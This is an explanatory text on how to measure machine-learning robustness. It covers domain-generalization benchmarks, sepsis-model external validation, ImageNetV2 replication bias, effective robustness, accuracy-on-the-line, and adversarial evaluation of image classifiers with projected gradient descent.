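A reference model can also show that a gap is not caused by transfer. Koh and colleagues trained models on records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, to predict which of them had one. The models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training specifically on those groups did not reduce the disparity. The models did worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, even though they made up over 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues think the records for these groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing, in which case more data of the same kind would not help.

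Even the transfer loss combines several effects, because a reference model also learns the target domain's labelling habits, how common each class is there, and any local link between input and label. Torralba and Efros mention annotators who call the same thing a "painting" in one dataset and a "picture" in another. A model that recognises paintings perfectly would still lose points for using the first dataset's label on the second. To check for such differences, a tester can relabel a sample of target items under the original rules and reweight the test so that each class is as common as it was in training.

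### Leaving out one domain at a time

A tester with several domains can hold out each in turn, train on the rest and average the results on the held-out domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed built around this procedure, with seven image datasets and nine training methods. Eight of the methods are designed to make models transfer better, for example by making the internal features of different domains look alike. The ninth is plain training, which minimises the average error over all the training data.

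On PACS, a dataset with four styles of picture, plain training scored 88.1% when art was the style left out, 78.0% for cartoons, 97.8% for photographs and 79.1% for sketches. The average, 85.7%, beat the best published result, 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the improvement came from their larger network, careful tuning and stronger data augmentation, all of which also raise ordinary accuracy. The network had already trained on photographs from ImageNet, so the 97.8% is weak evidence of transfer.

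The harder problem is choosing a model's settings, such as how fast it learns, without looking at the held-out domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of doing this, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, for a total of 45,900 networks. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

| Data for choosing the settings | Plain training | Best other method | Plain training, leaving out Colored MNIST |
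|---|---|---|---|
| Spare items from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| Each training domain, held out in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 | 68.7 |
| Spare items from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 | 70.7 |

In DomainBed, no method beat plain training by more than a point, while the choice of settings changed plain training's own score by five points. Much of that change comes from one dataset, Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which low digits tend to be red and high ones green. A model can learn to rely on the colour instead of the digit, and it then fails when a new domain changes the link between colour and label. Plain training scored as low as 34.2% on this task in DomainBed, worse than guessing between the two labels.

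Colored MNIST also shows how a test can exaggerate a new method's advantage. Invariant risk minimization, a method designed to handle changing links of this kind, scored 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for plain training, when the researchers chose settings using data from the test domain. When they used held-out data from the training domains instead, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%, respectively. Someone who tuned on the test domain could therefore report a gain of 12 points that no user would get, because users don't have labelled data from a domain they haven't encountered yet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings, and they ask researchers to label any result that relied on the test domain.

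Koh and colleagues reach a different conclusion about which rule is best. They chose settings on extra domains that were in neither the training set nor the test set, and found that this worked at least as well as using spare items from the training domains. They suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. Their wildlife dataset has 323 cameras, so setting some aside removes little of the variety in the training data, while setting aside one of three picture styles removes a third of it.

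### Worst-group accuracy

An average over domains can hide one in which the model is useless. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the model handles worst:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{g} A_g$$

In WILDS, a model that detects toxic online comments was right 92.2% of the time on average, but only 56.0% in its worst group. The groups depend on which demographic identities a comment mentions. Giving extra weight to the worst group during training raised the worst-group accuracy to 70.0%.

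Every group also appears in the training data, so the 36-point difference is not a cross-domain gap. It also isn't comparable with the 13.7 points for wheat, because a worst group always scores below the average unless all groups score the same. If some groups are small, one of them can score very low by chance alone. For product reviews, WILDS uses a less extreme measure, the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which was 53.8% compared with an average of 71.9%.

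Differences in accuracy between groups can also depend on the domain. On satellite images, accuracy differed between regions of the world only when the test images were from later years than the training images.

WILDS can't show how often a new domain hurts performance, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with large performance drops. They left out several real shifts that did little harm, including driving scenes from new locations and restaurant reviews by new users.

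### External validation in medicine

Medical researchers use the term "external validation" for testing a model at hospitals that did not help develop it. A much-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

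The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. In external validations, the first version of Epic's sepsis model scored between 0.47 and 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic released a second version in 2022 and reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

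Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84. The second did better everywhere:

| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
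| Risk score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that really had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median stay (days) | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each site first tuned the second version on its own past patients, so this tests it in use but not in an unseen domain. The second version also uses a different algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much the local tuning helped.

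The third row shows a problem that doesn't affect the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If Michigan had copied Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. A hospital that adopts such a model has to set its own threshold.

The share of alerts that are correct depends strongly on how common the condition is. In Oregon, the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases and correctly raised no alert for 88% of the other visits, so about a quarter of its alerts were right. With the same two rates at MetroHealth, where sepsis is much rarer, only about 8% of alerts would be right.

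The definition of sepsis affects a model's measured performance nearly as much as the hospital does. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested one set of predictions against three standard definitions, using 198,494 visits to a Boston-based health system. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. That range of 0.09 came from labelling alone and is close to the range of 0.10 across Wong's four health systems.

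Some patients are also easier to judge than others. Using the same definition as Wong's group, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.92 for emergency patients who went home and 0.75 for those the hospital admitted. MetroHealth and Emory had many very short visits, which probably explains part of their higher AUROCs. Comparing only admitted patients across the four systems would be fairer.

### ImageNetV2 and its correction

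A gap can also come from the way researchers build the new test. In 2019, Recht and colleagues made ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet, by following the original data collection process as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set.

Models do better on pictures with a high selection frequency, which is the share of paid annotators who agree that a picture matches its label. To make the new test set as hard as the original, Recht and colleagues collected about ten judgements per picture, both for candidates from the photo site Flickr and for a sample of the original images. They then picked candidates whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

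Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that this matching made the new test harder. Ten judgements give only a rough estimate of how clear a picture is, and most Flickr candidates are less clear than ImageNet pictures, which had already passed a filter. A candidate with eight votes out of ten is therefore more likely to be a mediocre picture that scored high by chance, while an ImageNet picture with eight votes is more likely to be a good one that scored low by chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that always land heads. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but on average half of their next flips will be tails.

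They also give a simple mathematical model. Suppose that the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution on Flickr and a Beta(α+1, β) distribution, which leans higher, in ImageNet. With n annotators per picture, the new test set's distribution is

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\; p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

If α and β are both 2, ten annotators produce a test set that is 71% like ImageNet and 29% like the unfiltered candidates. Forty annotators would reduce the unfiltered share to 9%.

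To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new judgements per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in Recht's data the new ones were two points higher. Reweighting the new test to match the original on these judgements cut the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty judgements per image still leave some noise, so the group also fitted a statistical model to account for it, which reduced the gap to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

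Recht's own data also support this explanation. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the original matching with five annotators per picture instead of ten, the gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as it should if their explanation is right. Most of the original drop came from harder pictures, but the exact size of the remaining gap is less certain. Another standard correction put it at 4.6 points, and neither correction allows for annotators who are generally stricter or more lenient than others.

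### When the "unseen" style is in the training data

The web is full of cartoons, sketches, and blurred or grainy pictures, so a model trained on web images, such as CLIP, may already have seen the styles that are meant to be new to it.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested CLIP on images outside its training domain. The researchers sorted web images into about 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They trained CLIP on photographs alone and compared it with CLIP trained on an equally large random sample of web images, an estimated 8 to 14% of which were renditions. Without the renditions, accuracy outside the photographic domain was clearly lower at every dataset size. Since the two training sets were equally large, a shortage of data can't explain the loss. Replacing some photographs with renditions also strongly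 affected accuracy on renditions.

CLIP's good results on unusual styles are therefore partly in-distribution results. The usual tests overstate how well it transfers, though it may still transfer to some extent. The cleanest remedy is to filter the training data and retrain, but few testers can afford to do this, and developers often keep the data private. A cheaper option is to test on artificial images, as LAION-C does.

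### Splitting an existing dataset by type

A tester who controls the training can also create an unseen domain by removing one type of case from a dataset. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 45,000 recorded traffic scenarios from Waymo, a self-driving car company. The models predict where road users will go next. One function describes each scenario, for example by a safety score, and another decides which scenarios to hold out for the test. All the data come from the same source, so differences in equipment or format can't affect the result. A random split serves as a control.

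The table gives the average change in error between familiar and held-out scenarios for five models. The distance error is how far the predicted end point is from the true one.

| Held-out scenarios | Distance error | Predicted collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random (control) | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| Many irrelevant road users, deleted for the test | +21.1% | −21.9% |
| High safety relevance | +10.9% | +25.6% |
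| Distinct road layouts | +13.0% | −5.4% |

The choice of score can reverse the conclusion. Deleting road users made the predicted paths less accurate but led to fewer predicted collisions, probably because there were fewer vehicles to hit.

The held-out roads were unfamiliar, which tends to raise error, but most were long and straight, which tends to lower it. A simple baseline model that ignores the map and other traffic had a distance error 4.6% lower on them than on familiar roads, while the error of a stronger model, AutoBot, rose by 36.6%.

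Navarro and colleagues give each model two scores. Quality compares its errors with the baseline's, and stability compares them with its own errors under the random split. The two rankings are nearly opposite, with the baseline last for quality and first for stability. But its lead in stability is doubtful. The baseline's distance error was about 10.6 metres under the random split, but about 8 metres on both the familiar and the held-out roads. Together those roads make up the whole dataset, so they can't both be easier than a random sample of it. The training run for the road split must have produced a better model.

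Navarro and colleagues trained each model once per split and argue that any difference in scores is therefore due to the shift, but a different random seed could also have changed them. Without the road split, the baseline would fall from first to fourth in stability among the five models.

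## Separating robustness from overall accuracy

A model that is good at a task usually does better than a weak model on shifted data too, so a higher score on shifted data is not enough to show greater robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two models. Model A falls from 80% accuracy on the ordinary test to 75% on the shifted one, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. B is more accurate on the shifted test, but Taori and colleagues would call A more robust because it lost 5 points and B lost 14.

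But the drop isn't a fair comparison either, as the results on corrupted images showed. Taori and colleagues instead proposed a measure called effective robustness, which is a model's shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy expected from an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy.

### Calculating effective robustness

The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a set of baseline models that nobody designed to be robust, and measure their accuracy on the ordinary test and on the shifted test.
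2. Transform every accuracy x with the logit function, ln(x / (1 − x)).
3. Fit a straight line through the transformed pairs.
4. Use the line to find the expected shifted accuracy for the clean accuracy of the model under study, and convert it back to a percentage.
5. Subtract the expected accuracy from the actual one.

In symbols, the expected accuracy β and the effective robustness ρ of a model f are

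$$\beta(x) = \text{expit}\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b\big), \qquad \rho(f) = A_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(A_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

where w and b are the slope and intercept of the line, and expit is the inverse of the logit.

The logit transformation is useful because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the relation between two accuracies has to bend near the top. The logit stretches both ends of the scale. It turns 50% into 0, 90% into 2.2 and 99% into 4.6, so the step from 90% to 99% is slightly longer than the step from 50% to 90%.

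Suppose the fitted line is logit(shifted) = 0.9 × logit(clean) − 0.6, and a model scores 80% on the ordinary test and 70% on the shifted one. The logit of 0.80 is 1.386, and 0.9 × 1.386 − 0.6 = 0.648. This converts back to an expected accuracy of 65.6%, so the model's effective robustness is 70 − 65.6 = +4.4 points.

| Clean accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Expected drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
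| 60% | 44.1% | 15.9 |
| 80% | 65.6% | 14.4 |
| 90% | 79.9% | 10.1 |
| 95% | 88.6% | 6.4 |

With this line, model A would have an effective robustness of +9.4 points and model B would have −3.9. An ordinary model with 95% clean accuracy loses far fewer points than one with 60%, but both have an effective robustness of zero.

The two tests need to cover the same categories. ObjectNet, a set of pictures of objects in varied scenes, shares only 113 categories with ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues calculated clean accuracy on only those categories.

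Effective robustness also partly corrects for shifted tests that are harder than the original. If the new pictures are harder for all models, the baseline models do worse on them too, and the line already includes the difference. The harder pictures in ImageNetV2 therefore inflate the drop in accuracy but should affect effective robustness much less.

### Results for 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions, including seven natural shifts, which use unmodified pictures. They fitted the lines to 78 standard models, which used no robustness technique and no training data beyond the usual ImageNet set. On ImageNetV2, the line accounted for almost all of the variation in shifted accuracy (R² rounded to 1.00). The share was 95% for ObjectNet and for one set of video frames, and 83% for another set of video frames.

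Most techniques for making models robust gave little or no effective robustness on these natural shifts. Training on much more data sometimes did, as these results for ImageNetV2 from Taori and colleagues show:

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-101 | Standard | 78.9% | −0.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.1% | −0.8 |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | Standard | 80.2% | +0.5 |
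| ResNet-101 | 300 million extra pictures | 79.2% | −0.2 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | The same 300 million, with self-training | 88.3% | +1.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet categories | 76.2% | +2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Pictures with defocus blur | 31.9% | +1.3 |

The gains are small. A standard model as accurate as EfficientNet-L2 would be expected to lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, and EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5, so the extra training removed about an eighth of the expected drop. The ResNet-101 trained on the same collection gained nothing, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. The standard models scatter by almost a point around their own trend line, so a model trained with a new method and showing half a point of effective robustness could easily be no more robust than a standard one.

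The last row shows why effective robustness isn't enough for choosing a model. Training on blurred pictures left this ResNet-50 wrong on two thirds of ordinary photographs, yet its effective robustness is about the same as that of much better models. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness:

$$\tau(f') = A_{\text{shifted}}(f') - A_{\text{shifted}}(f)$$

Here f′ is the model with a robustness technique and f is the same model without it. If the model in the worked example had been made by applying the technique to an ordinary model with 90% clean accuracy, the technique would have lowered accuracy on both tests. The resulting model's effective robustness would still be +4.4 points, but its relative robustness would be 70 − 79.9 = −9.9 points.

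This happened in practice with adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it. The technique gave an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on a test that takes the worst prediction among neighbouring video frames. But the average relative robustness of the ResNet-50 models was −8.5 points, so a user would have been better off without it.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) checked how widely the linear pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on familiar and shifted data. They transformed the accuracies with the probit, which is very similar to the logit.

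| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A newly collected version, CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after pre-training on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs only | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

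On CIFAR-10.2, old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or training it on as little as 1% of the images moved it along the line but not off it. This is good evidence that the line describes more than one family of models. The evidence in the last row is much weaker, since the line leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained.

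Miller and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model that produces a line. Suppose there are two equally common classes, with centres at μ and −μ, and the inputs scatter around each centre with the same standard deviation σ in all d dimensions. For a linear classifier with weights θ,

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{clean}}) = \frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \|\theta\|}$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose the shift multiplies μ by a, adds a step of length s in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the scatter by c. Replacing μ with aμ + sΔ and σ with cσ gives

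$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{clean}}) + \frac{s}{c\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term is close to zero. All linear classifiers therefore lie near a line with slope a/c, however they were trained. If a is 0.7 and c is 1, a classifier with 97.7% clean accuracy (a probit of 2) should have 91.9% accuracy after the shift (a probit of 1.4).

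The derivation also suggests that a model can rise above the line if its pre-training data contain information about the shift, because θ and Δ are then no longer independent. This may be why models pre-trained on ImageNet followed a different line on wildlife photographs, though similar models stayed on the usual line for satellite images.

The line can also fail if the scatter changes shape, because two classifiers with equal clean accuracy may rely on directions that the new scatter affects differently. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was only 0.44 with Gaussian noise that was independent from pixel to pixel, but 0.93 with noise that had the same pattern of variation as the images.

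### When the line fails or slopes downwards

When models' accuracy on ImageNet-A is plotted against their accuracy on ImageNet, the trend bends instead of following a straight line as it does for other tests. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while above that level each extra percentage point on ImageNet went with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. They fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50. A single line would have made models look more or less robust depending on how far their accuracy was from ResNet-50's.

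On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues found no useful linear relationship between accuracy at familiar hospitals and accuracy at a new one. Models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. With such a wide range, a model's accuracy at familiar hospitals gives little basis for calculating an expected accuracy at the new one.

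Models with higher accuracy on the ordinary test can even have lower accuracy on the shifted one. This can happen when a model uses a clue that helps on familiar data but misleads on new data. For example, a background may appear with one class in the training pictures and with another class in the new ones. A model that relies more on the background will then do better on the ordinary test and worse on the shifted one.

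Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found an inverse correlation on Camelyon17. They retrained the last layer of ten trained networks, using ten random seeds for each and between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy at familiar hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. The pattern was faint because the accuracies at familiar hospitals were so close together, but it became obvious when they added classifiers from a method that forces models to rely on different features.

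Wenzel and colleagues had earlier compared models on many datasets without finding a downward slope. Teney and colleagues argue that the selection of models hid it. In their own data, the downward slopes disappeared and the points formed a vertical line when they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. They also found downward slopes, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets with ordinary training methods. On two of these, choosing when to stop training based on the ordinary test would have missed the versions that did best on shifted data.

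Wrong labels in the training data can also cause a reversal. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), networks were trained on Colored MNIST until they made no training errors. When few labels were wrong, accuracy on shifted data rose with accuracy on familiar data, as usual, but when many were wrong, it fell. To fit a wrong label, a network has to memorise details unrelated to the class. Relying on those details may do little harm on familiar data but a lot when the details change.

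Sanyal and colleagues then trained over 400 models on satellite images with an artificial link between region and label. With 50% label noise, the slope was negative for models that fitted every training label. It was positive for models that did not, for example because training stopped early, and for models trained on correct labels. In a simulation with noisy labels, more training data raised familiar accuracy but lowered shifted accuracy, because the larger dataset also had more wrong labels to memorise. The satellite experiment shows what can cause a reversal, but because its label noise was so heavy, it is weak evidence of how often reversals happen in practice.

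A downward line also means that the expected shifted accuracy falls as clean accuracy rises. A model that improves on the ordinary test and stays the same on the shifted one therefore gains effective robustness, though few people would call that an improvement in robustness.

A tester should therefore plot the baseline models and report R² before reporting any effective robustness. If the shifted data has no labels, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) suggests instead measuring how often pairs of networks give the same answer on each test. If these agreement rates fall on a line, accuracy probably does too.

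When the fit slopes upward and R² is close to 1, the shifted test ranks the baseline models almost exactly as the ordinary test does. This doesn't prove that the shifted test is demanding, because the shift may be mild, or the clues the models rely on may work equally well on both tests.

### Choosing the baseline and the ordinary test

Effective robustness is measured relative to the baseline models. If a tester adds robust models to the baseline, the line rises and every model's score falls. So scores from different baselines aren't directly comparable, and a published score needs to come with a list of its baseline models.

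The choice of ordinary test matters just as much when models have different training data. Researchers had reported unusually high effective robustness for CLIP models, using ImageNet as the ordinary test even though the CLIP models had not trained on it. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of the advantage came from that choice.

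They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of 15 million captioned pictures. They made a second ordinary test from YFCC pictures held back from training and labelled them automatically by matching captions with ImageNet categories. The shifted test was ImageNetV2.

When ImageNet was the ordinary test, models trained on YFCC mostly had higher shifted accuracy than ImageNet-trained models with the same accuracy on the ordinary test. The order mostly reversed when YFCC was the ordinary test. A model does worse on an ordinary test that doesn't match its training data, which lowers the shifted accuracy expected of it and makes its actual shifted accuracy look better by comparison.

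The remedy of Shi and colleagues is to use both ordinary tests at once and fit a plane instead of a line:

$$\beta(x, y) = \text{expit}\big(w_x \,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\, \text{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

Here x and y are a model's accuracies on the two ordinary tests. To get a good spread of accuracies, they also trained models on parts of each dataset and on mixtures of the two. The table gives the results for ImageNet and LAION, another web collection, as average effective robustness over four shifted tests:

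| Training data | Models | ImageNet as the only ordinary test | Both ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 37 | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | 14 | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| Mixtures | 56 | +3.32 | +0.16 |

Shi and colleagues fitted both the line and the plane to all 107 models, so the overall average has to be close to zero with either one. The difference between the ImageNet and LAION models is more important, and it shrank from 11 points with the line to almost nothing with the plane. The plane also fits far better, with R² rising from 0.216 to 0.982 on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. For LAION-trained CLIP models left out of the fitting, the average error in expected accuracy fell from 22.6 points to 2.6.

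So most of CLIP's apparent advantage came from comparing it on the wrong test. A LAION model is still just as good a choice for classifying sketches, because LAION probably contains many sketches and a model that learned from them will do better. After the adjustment, this improvement counts as a benefit of broader training data rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar data.

After the adjustment, models pre-trained on LAION still had an effective robustness of +4.7 points when fine-tuned with WiSE-FT, a method that averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this because it is unclear what counts as the training distribution of a model with averaged weights.

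The method requires knowing every model's training data, so it can't be used on models whose developers keep that data private. It also assumes that the two ordinary tests resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted tests.

### A ratio with the same name

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) uses "effective robustness" to mean accuracy on shifted data divided by accuracy on clean data, or the share of accuracy retained. Ponnock notes that this conflicts with the older definition, but a reader who sees only the numbers could easily confuse the two.

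In the worked example, the model with 80% clean and 70% shifted accuracy has a ratio of 0.875. An ordinary model with 90% clean accuracy has an expected shifted accuracy of 79.9%, so its ratio is 0.887. The ordinary model is therefore more robust by the ratio, but by the definition of Taori and colleagues it scores zero and the other model scores +4.4 points. The ordinary model has the higher ratio because, on this line, the share of accuracy retained rises with clean accuracy.

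Ponnock's own results show the same reversal. The study compares two ways for a small image model to learn from a larger training effort by a "teacher" network. One model starts from the teacher's weights and then continues training (fine-tuning). The other starts from scratch and learns to copy the teacher's attention maps, which record how the network combines information from different parts of a picture. The table gives the fine-tuned model's robustness minus the copying model's, for three random seeds:

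| Measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, fine-tuned | 89.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Clean accuracy, copying | 82.5% | 86.1% | 88.0% |
| Difference in ratio | +0.058 | +0.032 | +0.018 |
| Difference from a fitted line, all 24 models as baseline | −0.018 | −0.012 | +0.053 |
| Difference from a fitted line, without the copying models | −0.084 | −0.046 | +0.042 |

The last two rows are in probit units, so only their signs can be compared with the ratios. The fine-tuned model is more robust for all three seeds when measured by the ratio, but the copying model is more robust for two of them when measured with a fitted line. Changing the baseline made the difference for seed 0 more than four times as large, even though the models and test results stayed the same.

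A second finding also reversed when a fitted line replaced the ratio. Across 15 runs of the copying method, the ratio rose with the length of training, with a correlation of +0.98. With a fitted line, the correlation was between −0.56 and −0.85, depending on the baseline. Longer training raised shifted accuracy, but by less than expected from the gain in clean accuracy. Ponnock treats the fitted lines as a rough check, because 24 models with clean accuracies between 82% and 89% are too few and too similar for a reliable fit.

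Comparing models with equal clean accuracy avoids the disagreement, since both definitions then rank them in the same order. Ponnock did this by saving copies of each model throughout training and pairing those with nearly the same clean accuracy. For the most accurate pairs, the ratios differed by at most half a percentage point.

Comparing models with matched clean accuracy still requires some care. Ponnock compared two fine-tuned models with clean accuracies of 87.10% and 87.18%. One was partway through its training schedule, and the other had completed a shorter one. Their ratios differed by 2 percentage points, in favour of the unfinished model.

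## Measuring error under deliberate attack

To measure robust accuracy, a tester must first decide what the attacker can do, then search for changes that make the model fail.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Someone attacking an image classifier may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one chosen label (a targeted attack). A model that withstands untargeted attacks also withstands targeted ones, so people who propose a defence normally test it against untargeted attacks.

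A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's weights and any defence around it. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and look at the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, because the inventor of a defence can't count on keeping the method secret. A defence may still use a small secret, as encryption uses a key, if its owner can easily replace the secret and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

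The attacker's capabilities are the changes the attacker may make. Most tests allow any change up to a maximum size, called the perturbation budget ε, so they need a way to measure the size of a change.

### Measuring the size of a change

Four distances are common. If δᵢ is the change to pixel i, then

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \quad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \quad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \quad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

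Suppose a grey picture has four pixels, each with a brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255. Here are two ways to alter it:

| New brightness | ℓ0 (pixels changed) | ℓ1 (total change) | ℓ2 (straight-line distance) | ℓ∞ (largest change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108, 92, 108, 92 | 4 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| 116, 100, 100, 100 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The two changes have the same ℓ2 norm. Of the two, an ℓ∞ budget of 8 allows only the change to all four pixels, while an ℓ0 budget of 1 allows only the change to a single pixel.

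Researchers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 levels becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. This is the standard ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Scores under this budget are not comparable with scores under the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, because each budget allows changes that the other forbids. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, while changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

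### Projected gradient descent

Even a tiny image has too many permitted alterations to test them all, and random sampling can easily miss rare faults. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials.

The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe one step of it, which for an ℓ∞ budget is

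$$x_{i+1} = \text{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

L is the loss, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. The gradient ∇L shows, for each pixel, whether more brightness would raise or lower the loss. The search works like this:

1. Start from a random picture within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient.
3. Make each pixel brighter or darker by α, whichever raises the loss.
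4. Move any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. This is the projection, "Proj".
5. Repeat, often 100 times or more, and check whether the label is now wrong.

With a budget of 8 and a step of 3, a pixel that starts at 100 and keeps getting brighter goes to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection lowers to 108. PGD uses the same kind of calculation as training a network, but it adjusts the picture to raise the loss instead of adjusting the weights to lower it.

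### Why a failed search proves nothing

If the search finds a permitted change that makes the model mislabel a picture, the model is not robust on that picture. If it finds nothing, either no such change exists or the search missed it. Measured robust accuracy counts both of these cases as successes, so it is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) presents a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, with software for testing them. In an example for users, Croce and colleagues test a CIFAR-10 model on 50 pictures. Without an attack, the model labels 46 correctly. Plain PGD leaves 29 correct, for a robust accuracy of 58%. An improved version of PGD leaves 27, and a further search with a different loss leaves 26, or 52%. The model is the same throughout, and its true robust accuracy on these pictures could be lower than 52%.

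When testers use several attacks, a picture should count as robust only if it survives all of them. Suppose a model classifies 60 of 100 pictures correctly under each of two attacks, but only 40 pictures survive both. The measured robust accuracy is then 40%, not 60%.

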